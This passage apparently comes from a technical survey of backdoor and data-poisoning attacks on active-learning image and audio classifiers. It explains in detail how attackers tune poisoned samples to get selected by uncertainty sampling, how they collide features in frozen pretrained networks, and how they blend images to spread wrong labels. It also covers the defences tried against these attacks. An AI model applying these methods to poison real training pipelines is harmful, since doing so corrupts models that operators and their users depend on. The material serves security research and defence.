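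With the defence in place, the attack's success rate was 15.5% with weaker triggers after 50 rounds and 23.2% with stronger ones after 20 rounds. "Double-Cross Attacks" estimates that more rounds might have added between one and ten percentage points to the second figure. Without the defence, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 67.67%. The comparison is only approximate because those tests used a different combination of trigger strengths.

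Robust training therefore prevented most of the attack's effect, but a backdoor that works on one image in five or six can still be useful. An attacker can submit several versions of a banned advertisement to try to get one past a filter. If each version had an independent 20% chance, at least one of five would get through about 67% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the same trigger might fail on every version of a picture.

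It is unclear from the two success rates whether the defence caused the system to select fewer triggered images or taught the model less from each one. Ledda and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training narrows the range over which an attacker can move uncertainty, so it could have done both. It protects less as the trigger approaches or exceeds the size of change used in training. The triggers in this test were somewhat visible, though the objects remained recognisable. No human labeller judged the triggered images.

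The defence also lowers accuracy. The published CIFAR-10 model classified 90% of clean images correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary model. Training it to resist changes twice as large would have reduced that figure to 81%. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did not try the defence on ImageNet because the available robust models had lost at least 20% in accuracy.

### Filtering out what active learning looks for

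Many defences against poisoning remove training samples that differ from the rest, but in active learning these are often the samples worth labelling. A road-scene classifier trained without any pictures of electric scooters will probably have low confidence when it classifies one, and a label for that picture is more useful than a label for another ordinary car. If an anomaly filter discards the picture, the classifier will not learn to recognise scooters.

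A filter could therefore undo much of the benefit of the selection rule. Suppose the rule selects 1,000 images, of which 50 carry a trigger and 200 show something the model hasn't seen before. A filter that flags all the triggered images and 80% of the new ones would remove 160 useful images to catch 50 harmful ones. A less strict filter would keep more useful images but also let more triggered ones through. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard this conflict as a fundamental problem for systems that must keep learning from new data, and leave a solution to later work.

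One possible defense is to look for patterns that many selected images share. Pictures of scooters vary in much the same way as pictures of cars, whereas Double-Cross images all contain the same layer of noise. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm for linear classifiers similarly lowers the weight of points that look unusual only as a group. However, its guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and an attacker could use several triggers at once.

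Training the labellers to spot triggers might also help, since the noise in one of the triggered photographs is visible when a person zooms in. But workers who spend seconds on each picture rarely zoom in, and instructions that describe one pattern would not help them recognise a different one. Once the model is trained, an operator could test it for a backdoor or slightly alter incoming images to destroy the trigger. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggested both defences but did not test them, and they expected faint triggers to make some detection methods less effective.

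### Automatic labels for confident samples

A service like Ground Truth gives attackers a reason to make the model more certain, because an object above the confidence threshold receives the model's own label and no person needs to look at it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could design a trigger that makes the model assign images to the target class with high confidence, but they did not test this.

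Such an image need not look like the target class to a person. An attacker could submit an image of a cat that the model confidently labels as a dog, and the wrong label would enter the dataset. Standard attacks on the predicted class are more useful here than against uncertainty sampling because they often produce confident mistakes. An attacker who can already fool the model may still want to poison its training data, because fooling a fixed model usually takes a separate calculation for each image, while a learned trigger works on many images without further queries.

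The threshold gives limited protection because the service calculates it from a random sample of the dataset. If poison makes up 0.1% of the dataset, a validation set of 1,000 objects will contain about one poisoned object. The 95% target describes accuracy on typical objects, and a high confidence score may not indicate a correct label when an attacker has designed the object to raise that score. The target also allows 500 errors among 10,000 automatic labels, so 100 poisoned labels could go unnoticed.

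In 2020, according to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, SageMaker included automatic labels in the next round of retraining, so a wrong label could influence later ones. AWS now describes a process that updates the labelling model only with labels from people. This should keep errors in the automatic labels out of the labelling model, but those labels still end up in the finished dataset, which customers use to train their own models. AWS recommends testing the labelling model on a random subset before using it in production. Testing on a clean random subset can reveal low accuracy but not a backdoor that responds only to a trigger.

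### Poisoning without a labeller

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked semi-supervised learning, in which people label a small set of examples and the model predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set. The model trains on its own predictions, updates them and trains again. In UDA, one of the methods Carlini attacked, the model starts to use a prediction once its confidence exceeds 0.95.

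The attacker wants the model to give one particular picture, x*, a chosen wrong class. Simply adding x* to the unlabelled data fails because the model is likely to guess its correct class. The attacker therefore takes a labelled example x′ of the desired class and submits a series of blends between the two pictures:

blend = (1 − a) · x′ + a · x*

The value of a rises from 0 to 1 along the series. The blend at a = 0 is the labelled example, so the model soon classifies it with confidence. The next blend is almost identical, so the model gives it the same class, and once it is confident enough, it trains on that prediction too. This training raises its confidence in the following blend. The wrong class spreads along the series until it reaches x*.

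Even a few images allow small steps. In an unlabelled set of 50,000 pictures, 0.1% is 50, and 50 evenly spaced blends would each move about 2% of the way from one picture to the other. Carlini found that placing more of the blends near the labelled example worked best. With his spacing, 62.5% of them fall in the half of the path nearer that example. This presumably helps establish the wrong class before the blends begin to resemble the other picture.

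Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was enough to make the model misclassify chosen pictures, whereas comparable clean-label attacks on fully labelled data needed about 1%. The attacker had to know at least some of the labelled examples, the type of network and the training method, but did not have to query the model. The more accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to attack, because their accuracy comes from spreading labels effectively from a few examples to similar unlabelled ones, and the attack relies on the same process. Carlini proposed two defences that find and remove poisoned examples. One of them monitors how training progresses, and in his tests it separated poisoned examples from clean ones perfectly.

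Human review would expose many of the blends, since a picture halfway along the series looks like two images overlaid. But reviewing all the unlabelled data would remove the reason for using it. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) extended the threat to backdoors, again through uninspected data.

A system that automatically labels only confident samples and sends uncertain ones to people might interrupt Carlini's attack. Before the wrong class has spread, the model should be least certain about blends near the middle of the series, so uncertainty sampling would tend to send those to a labeller, who could reject them. The attacker would need the wrong class to spread past the middle before the system selected those images, or would need enough other uncertain samples to use up the labelling budget.

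## Feature collisions when a pretrained network is reused, 2021

In 2021, Müller and Böttinger described an attack that needs no queries to the victim's model, whereas training a Double-Cross trigger could take hundreds of thousands. Many operators download a public network and train only a small classifier on top of it. The attack works because an attacker can download the same network.

### A fixed network and a small classifier

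This practice is a form of transfer learning. The public network, already trained on a large collection of images or sounds, turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The operator keeps the network's weights fixed, or "frozen", and uses it only as a feature extractor. The small classifier on top, called the head, learns to predict a class from the feature vector.

Müller and Böttinger extracted features from images with ResNet-50 and from sounds with YAMNet. ResNet-50 converts a CIFAR-10 image into 2,048 features. It has more than 25 million weights, so training all of them on a few hundred labelled images would probably make it memorise those images. The heads trained on the extracted features had only one or two layers. After each new label, they retrained the head and used entropy sampling to pick the next input from the pool.

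The attacker can add unlabelled samples to the pool and knows which public network the operator uses. The attacker never sees the head or its predictions, doesn't know the selection rule and can't change the labels. This doesn't fit the usual scale from white-box to black-box, because the attacker has nearly all of the model's parameters but none of its predictions. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes this kind of threat as quite realistic because most transfer learning starts from standard public models.

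### Moving different images to the same point

The attacker chooses a point μ in the space of feature vectors. For each image x, the attacker then looks for noise δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

where f is the extractor. The first term moves the image's features towards μ, and the second keeps the noise faint. The number β sets the balance between them. The head doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker can do the whole calculation without contacting the victim. It took one to two minutes per sample on an ordinary processor, or ten to sixteen hours for 500 samples.

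Earlier work had used such "feature collisions" to change the prediction for a single picture. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave a picture of one class nearly the same features as a target picture of another class. They added this picture, with its correct label, directly to 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, so no selection rule had to choose it. They then retrained the last layer of a network whose other layers were frozen. The classifier misclassified the target in all 1,099 trials, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average.

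Müller and Böttinger moved hundreds of samples from different classes to one point, the zero vector. They found that this point worked better than the others they considered. In their view, the head is uncertain there partly because genuine inputs almost never have such features.

The arithmetic of a one-layer head suggests a more direct reason. For a feature vector v, the head gives class k the score

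score = wₖ·v + bₖ

where wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constant for that class. If v is zero, the weights have no effect and only the constants remain. These usually start at zero and may still be small after a few rounds of training. With three classes and constants of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the entropy is 1.095 out of a possible 1.099. The attacker can therefore guess a point of high uncertainty without seeing the head.

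A near-tie between all the classes also has a near-maximum least-confidence score and a very small margin, so the attack should also work against least-confidence and margin sampling. Müller and Böttinger tested it only against entropy sampling.

### Why correct labels do not help

Labelling a sample normally makes the model more certain about similar samples, so they fall in the ranking. But suppose a picture of a dog and a picture of a ship both have the feature vector μ. The labeller sees the pictures and labels both correctly. The head receives only the feature vectors, so it gets the same input with two different labels, and no head, however complex, can classify both pictures correctly.

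If ten classes are equally common among the collided images, the head minimises its training loss by giving each class a probability of 0.1 at μ. It can then classify at most one in ten of these images correctly. This prediction also has the highest possible entropy, 2.30, so the remaining collided images stay at the top of the ranking. If 90% of the collided images were dogs and the rest were cats, the entropy at μ would fall towards 0.33, and uncertainty sampling would soon select other images. Müller and Böttinger therefore used equal numbers from each class. They also started with images whose features were already close to zero to make the calculation easier.

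The collided images also teach the head very little about genuine ones. In a one-layer head, a training step changes the weights for class k in proportion to

(pₖ − yₖ) · v

where pₖ is the predicted probability of the class, and yₖ is 1 if the labeller chose that class and 0 otherwise. When v is zero, the weights don't change at all, and only the constants can learn. The real collisions were not exact, but the noise reduced the attacker's objective by 98% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset.

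### How much accuracy the attack cost

Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes) and on recordings of ten spoken commands such as "left" and "yes". Each head started with 20 clean labelled samples. The active learner then chose 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poisoned samples, and a simulated labeller gave each chosen sample its correct class.

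| Data | Layers in head | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Poisoned share of the 500 labels | Share expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 1.6% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 1.3% |
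| Spoken commands | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% |

The enrichment factor ranged from about 7 to about 77. With one-layer heads, it reached the highest possible value because every label went to a poisoned sample. The attack was also very effective against two-layer heads, so the attacker didn't need to know the head's design.

The accuracy loss of more than 50 percentage points that Müller and Böttinger highlight comes from a single test, on STL-10 with a one-layer head. The STL-10 models were the only ones that worked well before the attack. The models for spoken commands reached only about 25% accuracy on clean data, where guessing would give 10%.

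Accuracy under attack seems to depend on how many clean labels the head received. On STL-10, the two-layer head received 70 clean labels beyond the initial 20 and reached 70%, while the one-layer head had only the initial 20 and reached 34.7%. On CIFAR-10, the head with 84 extra clean labels reached 34.1%, compared with 26.7% for the other. For the spoken commands, the two heads differed by one clean label, and both ended near 14%. This suggests the attack did most of its damage by wasting labels. Testing each head after its first 20 labels would have shown whether the poison also made the head less accurate, but Müller and Böttinger don't report that comparison.

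If wasted labels are the main cause, the attacker needs about one poisoned sample for every label the operator can assign. In the STL-10 tests, this meant controlling an eighth of the pool. With only 50 poisoned images, the attacker could have used up at most a tenth of the 500 labels, and the attack might have done little harm to the model.

The claim that people would not notice the noise also has limited support. Müller and Böttinger show four poisoned photographs that look almost the same as the originals, and they published the altered recordings. But unlike the Double-Cross study, theirs did not test human labellers.

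### Retraining the extractor

As a defence, Müller and Böttinger unfroze the extractor and trained it together with the head. They report that this completely removed the effect of the attack, but give no accuracy figures.

Shafahi and colleagues had already seen why retraining helps. With a frozen network, their poisoned picture rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. When they retrained every layer, the boundary barely moved. The early layers changed instead, so that the poisoned picture's features returned to those of its own class. Retraining would likewise give collided pictures of dogs and ships different features again, and their labels, which were correct all along, would become useful.

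Some feature-collision attacks still worked when every layer was retrained. Shafahi and colleagues changed the target's predicted class in up to 60% of trials by using about 50 poisoned pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target.

Müller and Böttinger don't consider unfreezing the feature extractor a satisfactory defence. It takes many labelled samples, which the operator doesn't have at the start, so the attacker can fill the training set in the meantime. It also requires much more computation than training only the head. On a small dataset, it may cause the overfitting that freezing the extractor was meant to prevent.

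Switching to a different public extractor might take less work. The labels belong to the images, so the operator could keep them and recompute only the features. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, says that feature collisions are impractical without detailed knowledge of the extractor, because features that coincide in one network may not coincide in another. The operator could also look for groups of varied images with almost identical features, which should be rare in clean data. Müller and Böttinger tested neither defence.

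A filter that the same researchers developed for other attacks would probably not help. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) train a model on all the data, remove the samples whose labels have a very low probability under the model, and repeat. The filter relies on a large majority of the samples being clean, and they tested it with up to 10% poisoned data. After a fully successful collision attack, 500 of the 520 labelled samples are poisoned. Even a perfect filter would leave only the initial 20, and the effort spent labelling the other 500 would still be wasted.

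### Newer pretrained networks

No one appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment with a newer extractor, although the setting remains common. In *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning*, Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules, including entropy and margin sampling, using a linear head on frozen features from DINOv2, a widely used public image network. On clean photographs in 100 classes, margin sampling reached 82.6% accuracy by the fourth round, compared with 78.7% for random selection and 67.0% for entropy sampling. An operator using such features may therefore have reason to avoid entropy sampling even without an attacker.

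The newer features are also easy to disrupt. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered images to push their features as far as possible from the originals, without using the classifier on top. They changed each input value by at most about 8/255. With frozen DINOv2 features, accuracy on ten ImageNet classes fell to 0.2%. An attacker can therefore move the features a long way without knowing the classifier, but moving many images to the same chosen point is a different task.

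Pulfer and colleagues also measured how well retraining protects a network against noise made for its public version. The table gives three networks' accuracy on the altered images.

| Network | Frozen | Retrained with LoRA | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA is a popular method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It gave little protection, so an operator who chooses it because it takes less compute than full retraining may remain exposed. Full retraining worked well, but Pulfer and colleagues retrained the networks on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled images, so the results don't show how much protection a few hundred labels would give. The noise rarely transferred between networks, and it stopped working after changes such as resizing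 or flipping the image, which an operator could easily apply before computing the features. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) proposes another way to harden DINOv2, by training ten additional input tokens that the network processes alongside the image.

It can be difficult for an attacker to make an image with exactly the features they want. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to lower the overall accuracy of linear heads on frozen networks, without active learning. They first calculated the features that would do the most harm, then looked for images that would produce them. On CIFAR-10, with poison equal to 3% of the clean training data, accuracy fell from 93% to 50% when they inserted the harmful features directly. It fell by only about seven points when they used images instead and removed those with abnormally large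 pixel values. The losses were similar with a newer type of network and with CLIP's image encoder. On medical images of tissue, which differ more than CIFAR-10 from the photographs used to train the extractor, accuracy fell by 15 points.

These heads were trained on far more clean labels than those in the 2021 study. In one test, Lu and colleagues added 50,000 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones and again removed the abnormal images before training. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to just under 80%.

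## Backdoor samples tuned for high uncertainty, 2025

Müller and Böttinger's attack could fill a labelled set with poisoned samples, but it left nothing in the model for an attacker to exploit later. In August 2025, Zhi and colleagues set out to plant a backdoor through pool-based active learning with a fixed number of labels per round. The Double-Cross attack by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had planted one through stream-based active learning, using a trigger designed to make the model uncertain. Zhi and colleagues' attack, ALA, uses a standard trigger and alters the underlying photograph until the model is uncertain about the combined image.

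### Choosing and tuning the photographs

As in Double-Cross, the attacker needs photographs of the target class. ALA ranks the unlabelled images by entropy. The attacker looks through them from the top of the ranking and keeps those that show the target class. If ten classes are equally common near the top, finding 50 photographs of the target class means looking through about 500 images.

Adding the trigger can make the model more confident and undo this advantage. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, entropy sampling picked none of the untuned poisoned images in the first round. ALA therefore tunes each image with a genetic algorithm. In each cycle, it makes variants with random changes to noise, blur, brightness and contrast, adds the trigger to each, and measures the entropy. It then starts the next cycle from the highest-entropy variant, without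 the trigger. Zhi and colleagues tested up to 15 cycles and found that five gave most of the benefit.

The threat model is white-box, but the search uses only the model's confidence scores, so a grey-box attacker could probably run it too. Running 15 cycles for 50 photographs works out to about 75,000 queries, a seventh of the maximum for one Double-Cross trigger on ImageNet.

### The pools and the triggers

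The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with a different standard network for each. Each network was already trained on the original training images and had to adapt to damaged ones. Zhi and colleagues built the pool by applying random visual damage to each test image until the network misclassified it, which yielded about 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

In each of ten rounds, the system selected 1% of the pool by entropy, margin, least confidence or random choice. A simulated labeller gave every selected image its true class. Poison made up 0.5% or 1% of the pool. The results are averages over all ten classes, each used in turn as the target.

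Zhi and colleagues used two existing clean-label triggers, SIG and CL. SIG overlays a sinusoidal pattern of light and dark bands on the whole image. CL adds a small patch and adversarial noise that makes the object harder for a model to recognise.

A pool in which the model gets every image wrong is unusual. In an ordinary pool, the model would be uncertain about fewer images, so poisoned images would have less competition for selection, but the attacker would also have fewer uncertain images to start from.

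### How much poison the rules selected

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for the SIG trigger with 0.5% poison. "Tuned" means after 15 cycles of the search.

| Selection rule | Poison selected in first round, untuned | Poison selected in first round, tuned | Final attack success, untuned | Final attack success, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 23.8% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |
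| Margin | 4.6% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Random choice | 1.6% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 16.4% |

Zhi and colleagues do not report what share of each batch was poison, but it can be calculated from these figures. The poison supply equalled 0.5% of the pool, and entropy sampling selected 89.4% of it, or 0.447% of the pool. The first labelled batch was 1% of the pool, so about 45% of that batch was poison. The enrichment factor was 89, close to the maximum of 100 for a rule that selects one image in a hundred. The same calculation gives a poison share of 48% for least confidence, 16% for margin and 0.4% for random choice.

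When 1% of the pool was poisoned, the number of poisoned images equaled the size of the first batch. Entropy sampling selected 73.4% of them, so nearly three quarters of the batch was poisoned. The final attack success rate rose only to 48.1%.

A success rate of 10% probably means no backdoor. If a trigger has no effect and the test includes images of every class, the shares of images assigned to the ten classes add up to 100%, so the average success rate over ten target classes is exactly 10%. Several tests in which the trigger failed gave almost exactly this figure. If 10% is the baseline, random choice left a weak backdoor, with a success rate about six points higher, while entropy sampling with tuned poison produced one with a success rate about 34 points higher.

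### Little changes after the first round

Nearly all the tuned poison that the system selected was in the first batch. Under entropy and least confidence, the selection rates were the same after ten rounds as after one. Under margin sampling, the rate rose from 32.4% to 35.5%, so the system selected 4.6% of the remaining poison over the next nine rounds. Random choice would have selected about 9%.

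Zhi and colleagues think the first retraining moved the decision boundary, so images tuned for the old model no longer looked uncertain to the new one. The model may also have grown more confident about photographs containing the trigger as it learned the backdoor. The remaining poisoned images were also the ones that had scored lowest at the start. Whatever the cause, an attacker who can add images only once has to get them selected in the first round.

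The backdoor formed just as quickly, with attack success under entropy sampling at 41.2% after the first round. It then varied between 41.3% and 47.3% while the amount of labelled poison stayed the same, so a difference of a few points between two sampling rules may be due to chance.

Attack success seems to have depended mainly on how many poisoned images were labeled. Entropy sampling selected 29.1% of the untuned poisoned images over ten rounds, and the attack succeeded 29.7% of the time. Margin sampling selected 30.1% of the poisoned images tuned for ten cycles, and the attack succeeded 28.5% of the time. Tuning got more images selected, with no sign that each tuned image had more effect on the model once labeled.

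### Is margin sampling safer?

On all three datasets, margin sampling selected far less of the tuned poison than entropy or least confidence. With the SIG trigger at 0.5%, the first-round selection rate on Fashion-MNIST was 7.2% under margin sampling and 86.0% under entropy. An operator might conclude that switching to margin sampling is an easy defence.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the attacker chose and tuned every photograph for high entropy, even when the system used margin sampling. A perfectly even prediction over ten classes would rank first under all three rules, but the search only gets close to one. Suppose the model assigns 0.20 to the leading class, 0.12 to the next and 0.085 to each of the other eight. The entropy is 2.25 out of a maximum of 2.30, which few genuine images will match, but the margin between the top two classes is 0.08. If the margins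 in a pool of 10,000 images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 100 smallest would all be below about 0.01, so margin sampling would not select the poisoned image in a batch of 100.

Least-confidence sampling lacks the same accidental protection, because a nearly even prediction also has a very low top probability. Tuning samples for high entropy therefore works against both entropy and least-confidence sampling.

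An attacker who knew that the system used margin sampling would tune for a small margin instead. That only requires a tie between two classes, and the Double-Cross attack had already used the margin as its target. Zhi and colleagues say that their search could use any measure of uncertainty, but they report no test with the margin. Margin sampling might be as easy to exploit as entropy sampling, or easier. It might instead offer some protection, since uncertain images with two close candidate classes are common, and a backdoor sample would need a smaller margin than many of them to be selected.

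The results show that an attacker who guesses the wrong sampling rule loses much of the advantage, which is some evidence for keeping the rule secret or changing it between rounds. But even a wrong guess helped the attacker, since tuning for entropy raised first-round selection under margin sampling from 4.6% to 32.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Why selection alone is not enough

Zhi and colleagues forced all the poison into the first batch to see how well the triggers could work at best. The table compares this control with the tuned attack, again with 0.5% poison.

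| Images | Trigger | Success with all poison labelled | Success under entropy | Success under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 46.0% | 43.7% | 16.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SIG | 33.3% | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| SVHN | SIG | 91.6% | 93.0% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CL | 55.1% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CL | 35.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| SVHN | CL | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With the SIG trigger, entropy sampling came close to the control, in which every poisoned image is labelled. Better tuning could therefore add little on CIFAR-10, where the trigger itself limits success to roughly 46% at this amount of poison. The control only estimates the limit, and the attack slightly exceeded the control in a few cases, by no more than the usual variation between rounds.

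The limit is low because the labels are correct. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) explains that a clean-label sample already fits the target class. If the backdoor trigger is a pattern of stripes, a model trained on a striped photograph of a cat labelled "cat" can learn from the cat and ignore the stripes. If the attacker could label a striped photograph of a dog "cat", the stripes would be the only clue to that label. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and still succeed less often.

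Attackers can get around part of this problem by choosing photographs of objects that are hard to recognise. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports that adding triggers to the hardest samples of the target class raised the success rate. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work by Gao and colleagues that picked hard samples by training loss, among other measures, and explains that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut because these samples are difficult to classify. None of this work was about active learning, but uncertainty sampling selects much the same samples, so an operator who labels the most uncertain images also labels those most likely to make a clean-label trigger work.

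### Why the CL trigger mostly failed

On SVHN, the CL trigger had no effect even when every poisoned image received a label, so getting more of them selected could not make the attack work. With 1% poison, entropy sampling selected 67.3% of the tuned images over ten rounds, and attack success was still 10.1%.

Zhi and colleagues conclude that CL is ineffective in active learning, probably because its trigger is weaker and harder to learn than SIG's. This explanation fits the results on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10, where the CL control reached 55.1%, more than the SIG control. Tuned CL poison reached only 25.0% on CIFAR-10, although entropy sampling selected 81.0% of it.

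The tuning may have interfered with the trigger. CL depends on noise that hides the object, and the noise may have hidden it less well in the variants with the highest entropy. The control gives the same figure for every amount of tuning, so it probably used a single set of images, perhaps untuned ones. Forcing the tuned images into the first batch would have tested for this interference.

### The headline figure of 94%

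The success rate of up to 94% in the paper's summary comes from SVHN with the SIG trigger and 1% poison. In that setting, the tuned attack reached 94.0% under entropy sampling and 94.1% under least-confidence sampling.

Random choice did nearly as well in that setting, with success rates of 74.5% to 84.4% over four sets of runs and an average of 79.0%, although it sent only about a tenth of the poison for labelling. Untuned poison reached 91.6% under least confidence. Most of the 94% is therefore due to a trigger that the SVHN network learns from very few examples, and tuning added two to seven points. The paper also cites a 43% improvement over random choice, but the gap in this setting was about 10 to 20 points.

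The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of what tuning can do, because random choice produced almost no backdoor there.

### What the operator would see

The backdoor did not reduce accuracy on clean images. On the damaged CIFAR-10 images, the model reached 55.2% accuracy under entropy sampling with tuned poison and 55.0% with no poison in the pool. Poison made up almost half of the first batch but only about 4.5% of all labeled samples after ten rounds.

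On CIFAR-10, entropy sampling carried the risk without any benefit; random choice gave 57.8% and margin sampling 57.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, all three uncertainty rules beat random choice by two or three points. On SVHN, margin sampling did slightly better than the other methods.

About 45 of the 100 images in the first batch would come from one class, instead of ten or so, and a count of the labels could raise suspicion. The images would also share a visible pattern. Zhi and colleagues describe the triggers as imperceptible, but the SIG waves change brightness by up to about a fifth of the full scale, six times the limit of 8/255 used in many experiments with altered images. The damage to the other images in the pool might help disguise the pattern, but no human labeller took part, so the claim that people would not notice is untested.

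### Without the victim's model

The attack's greatest weakness is that the attacker needs the victim's own model. When Zhi and colleagues tuned the poison on a different model, both the selection rate and attack success fell to about the level of random choice, even if the two models differed only in their random starting weights. Common methods for making attacks transfer, such as tuning against several models at once, did not help. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

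The reason appears to be that two equally accurate models are uncertain about different images. Earlier attacks avoided the problem. Double-Cross queried the victim directly, and the feature-collision attack used a public network that the victim had also downloaded.

This is a reason for operators to keep the parameters private and hide confidence scores from outsiders. Doing so wouldn't remove the threat entirely, because random choice was enough to plant a strong backdoor on SVHN. If an attack without access to the model matches random choice there, it would still succeed about four times out of five with 1% poison.

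### Poison added before and after selection

Four months before ALA, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology tested poison that was not tuned for the selection rule. The thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), compared an attacker who puts poisoned images into the pool with one who alters images after the system has selected them. The second attacker, who might work at a labelling company, doesn't have to influence the selection rule.

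All of the thesis's experiments selected samples by least confidence, so they don't compare selection rules. In this experiment, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). The system selected 1,500 images in each of 15 rounds. The two triggers were LIRA, which adds faint noise fitted to the model, and WaNet, which bends the image slightly. The table gives the final attack success.

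| Images | Trigger | Poison | Added before selection | Added after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 1% | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | LIRA | 5% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 1% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 1% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 5% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 1% | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
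| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 1% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 5% | 79.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 1% | 51.0% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 5% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

Poisoning images after selection did better than poisoning them in the pool in all 12 comparisons, by 16 points on average. According to Mendez, this is because every image altered after selection is certain to enter training, while an image altered in the pool may not be selected.

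The number of poisoned images alone may not explain the difference. Over 15 rounds, the system labelled 22,500 images, or 47% of the CIFAR-10 pool. At 1%, the first attacker had 474 poisoned images in that pool. If the rule had selected them at the average rate, about 225 would have been labelled, the same number that the second attacker altered. So either the rule selected fewer than that, or the poisoned images arrived too late or too unevenly to work as well. The thesis does not report how many poisoned images the rule selected, which would help decide between these explanations.

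Because the system labelled so much of the pool, the selection rule could not have raised the poison's share of the labelled data above about 2.1 times its share of the pool, or 1.4 times on GTSRB. The high success rates in the "before" column therefore don't show that untuned poison would work when labels are scarce. Tuning made a much bigger difference in the ALA experiments, where the system labelled only a tenth of the pool.

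In the figures from Mendez's thesis, accuracy on clean images of traffic signs fell by 16 to 32 points when the poison was in the pool and by 9 to 14 points when the attacker added it after selection. Mendez describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as low, but an operator would notice a drop of either size.

### When the attacker also changes the labels

Most of Mendez's attacks, apparently including those in the table, also changed the poisoned images' labels to the attacker's class. An honest labeller would defeat such an attack if the images were in the pool. Changing the labels also reverses which images make the best poison.

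Mendez selected each batch by least-confidence sampling, then altered the images the model was most certain about, those it was least certain about, or a random subset. On CIFAR-10, Mendez poisoned 5% of each batch and changed the labels of the poisoned images.

| Network | Success, most certain | Success, random | Success, most uncertain | Accuracy lost, most certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 89.8% | 72.8% | 33.1% | 9.0 points |
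| ResNet | 80.5% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 32.0 points |
| Inception | 91.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 1.4 points |

*Active Poisoning* (2024), a study of attacks on systems that read brain signals, uses the same principle. Its attack relabels the samples with the lowest uncertainty, because they lie far from the decision boundary and a wrong label there distorts the boundary most.

The training loss explains the apparent contradiction with the work on hard samples. The Double-Cross attack showed that a label changes the model more when the model gives that class a low probability. If the model gives a photograph's correct class a probability of 0.98 and another class 0.01, the wrong label has about 50 times as much influence as the correct one (0.99 against 0.02). For an uncertain photograph with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the two labels have almost equal influence. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects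 the samples that most help an attacker who has to rely on honest labels and avoids the confident ones that most help an attacker who controls the labels.

A high attack success rate does not always indicate a hidden backdoor. On GTSRB, poisoning the most certain images gave ResNet an attack success rate of 94.6% but lowered its accuracy by 66 points. A model that assigned nearly every image to the target class would produce a similar result.

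Mendez also tested clean-label poison, added after selection to images of the target class. With WaNet and 5% poison, the small network reached 95.1% on MNIST and 92.5% on CIFAR-10, but only 43.7% on GTSRB. A batch of 1,500 images spread over 43 classes contains about 35 of the target class on average, fewer than half of the 75 the attacker was allowed to alter. An operator could detect this tampering by comparing each selected file with the original in the pool.

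### Was ALA the first attack of its kind?

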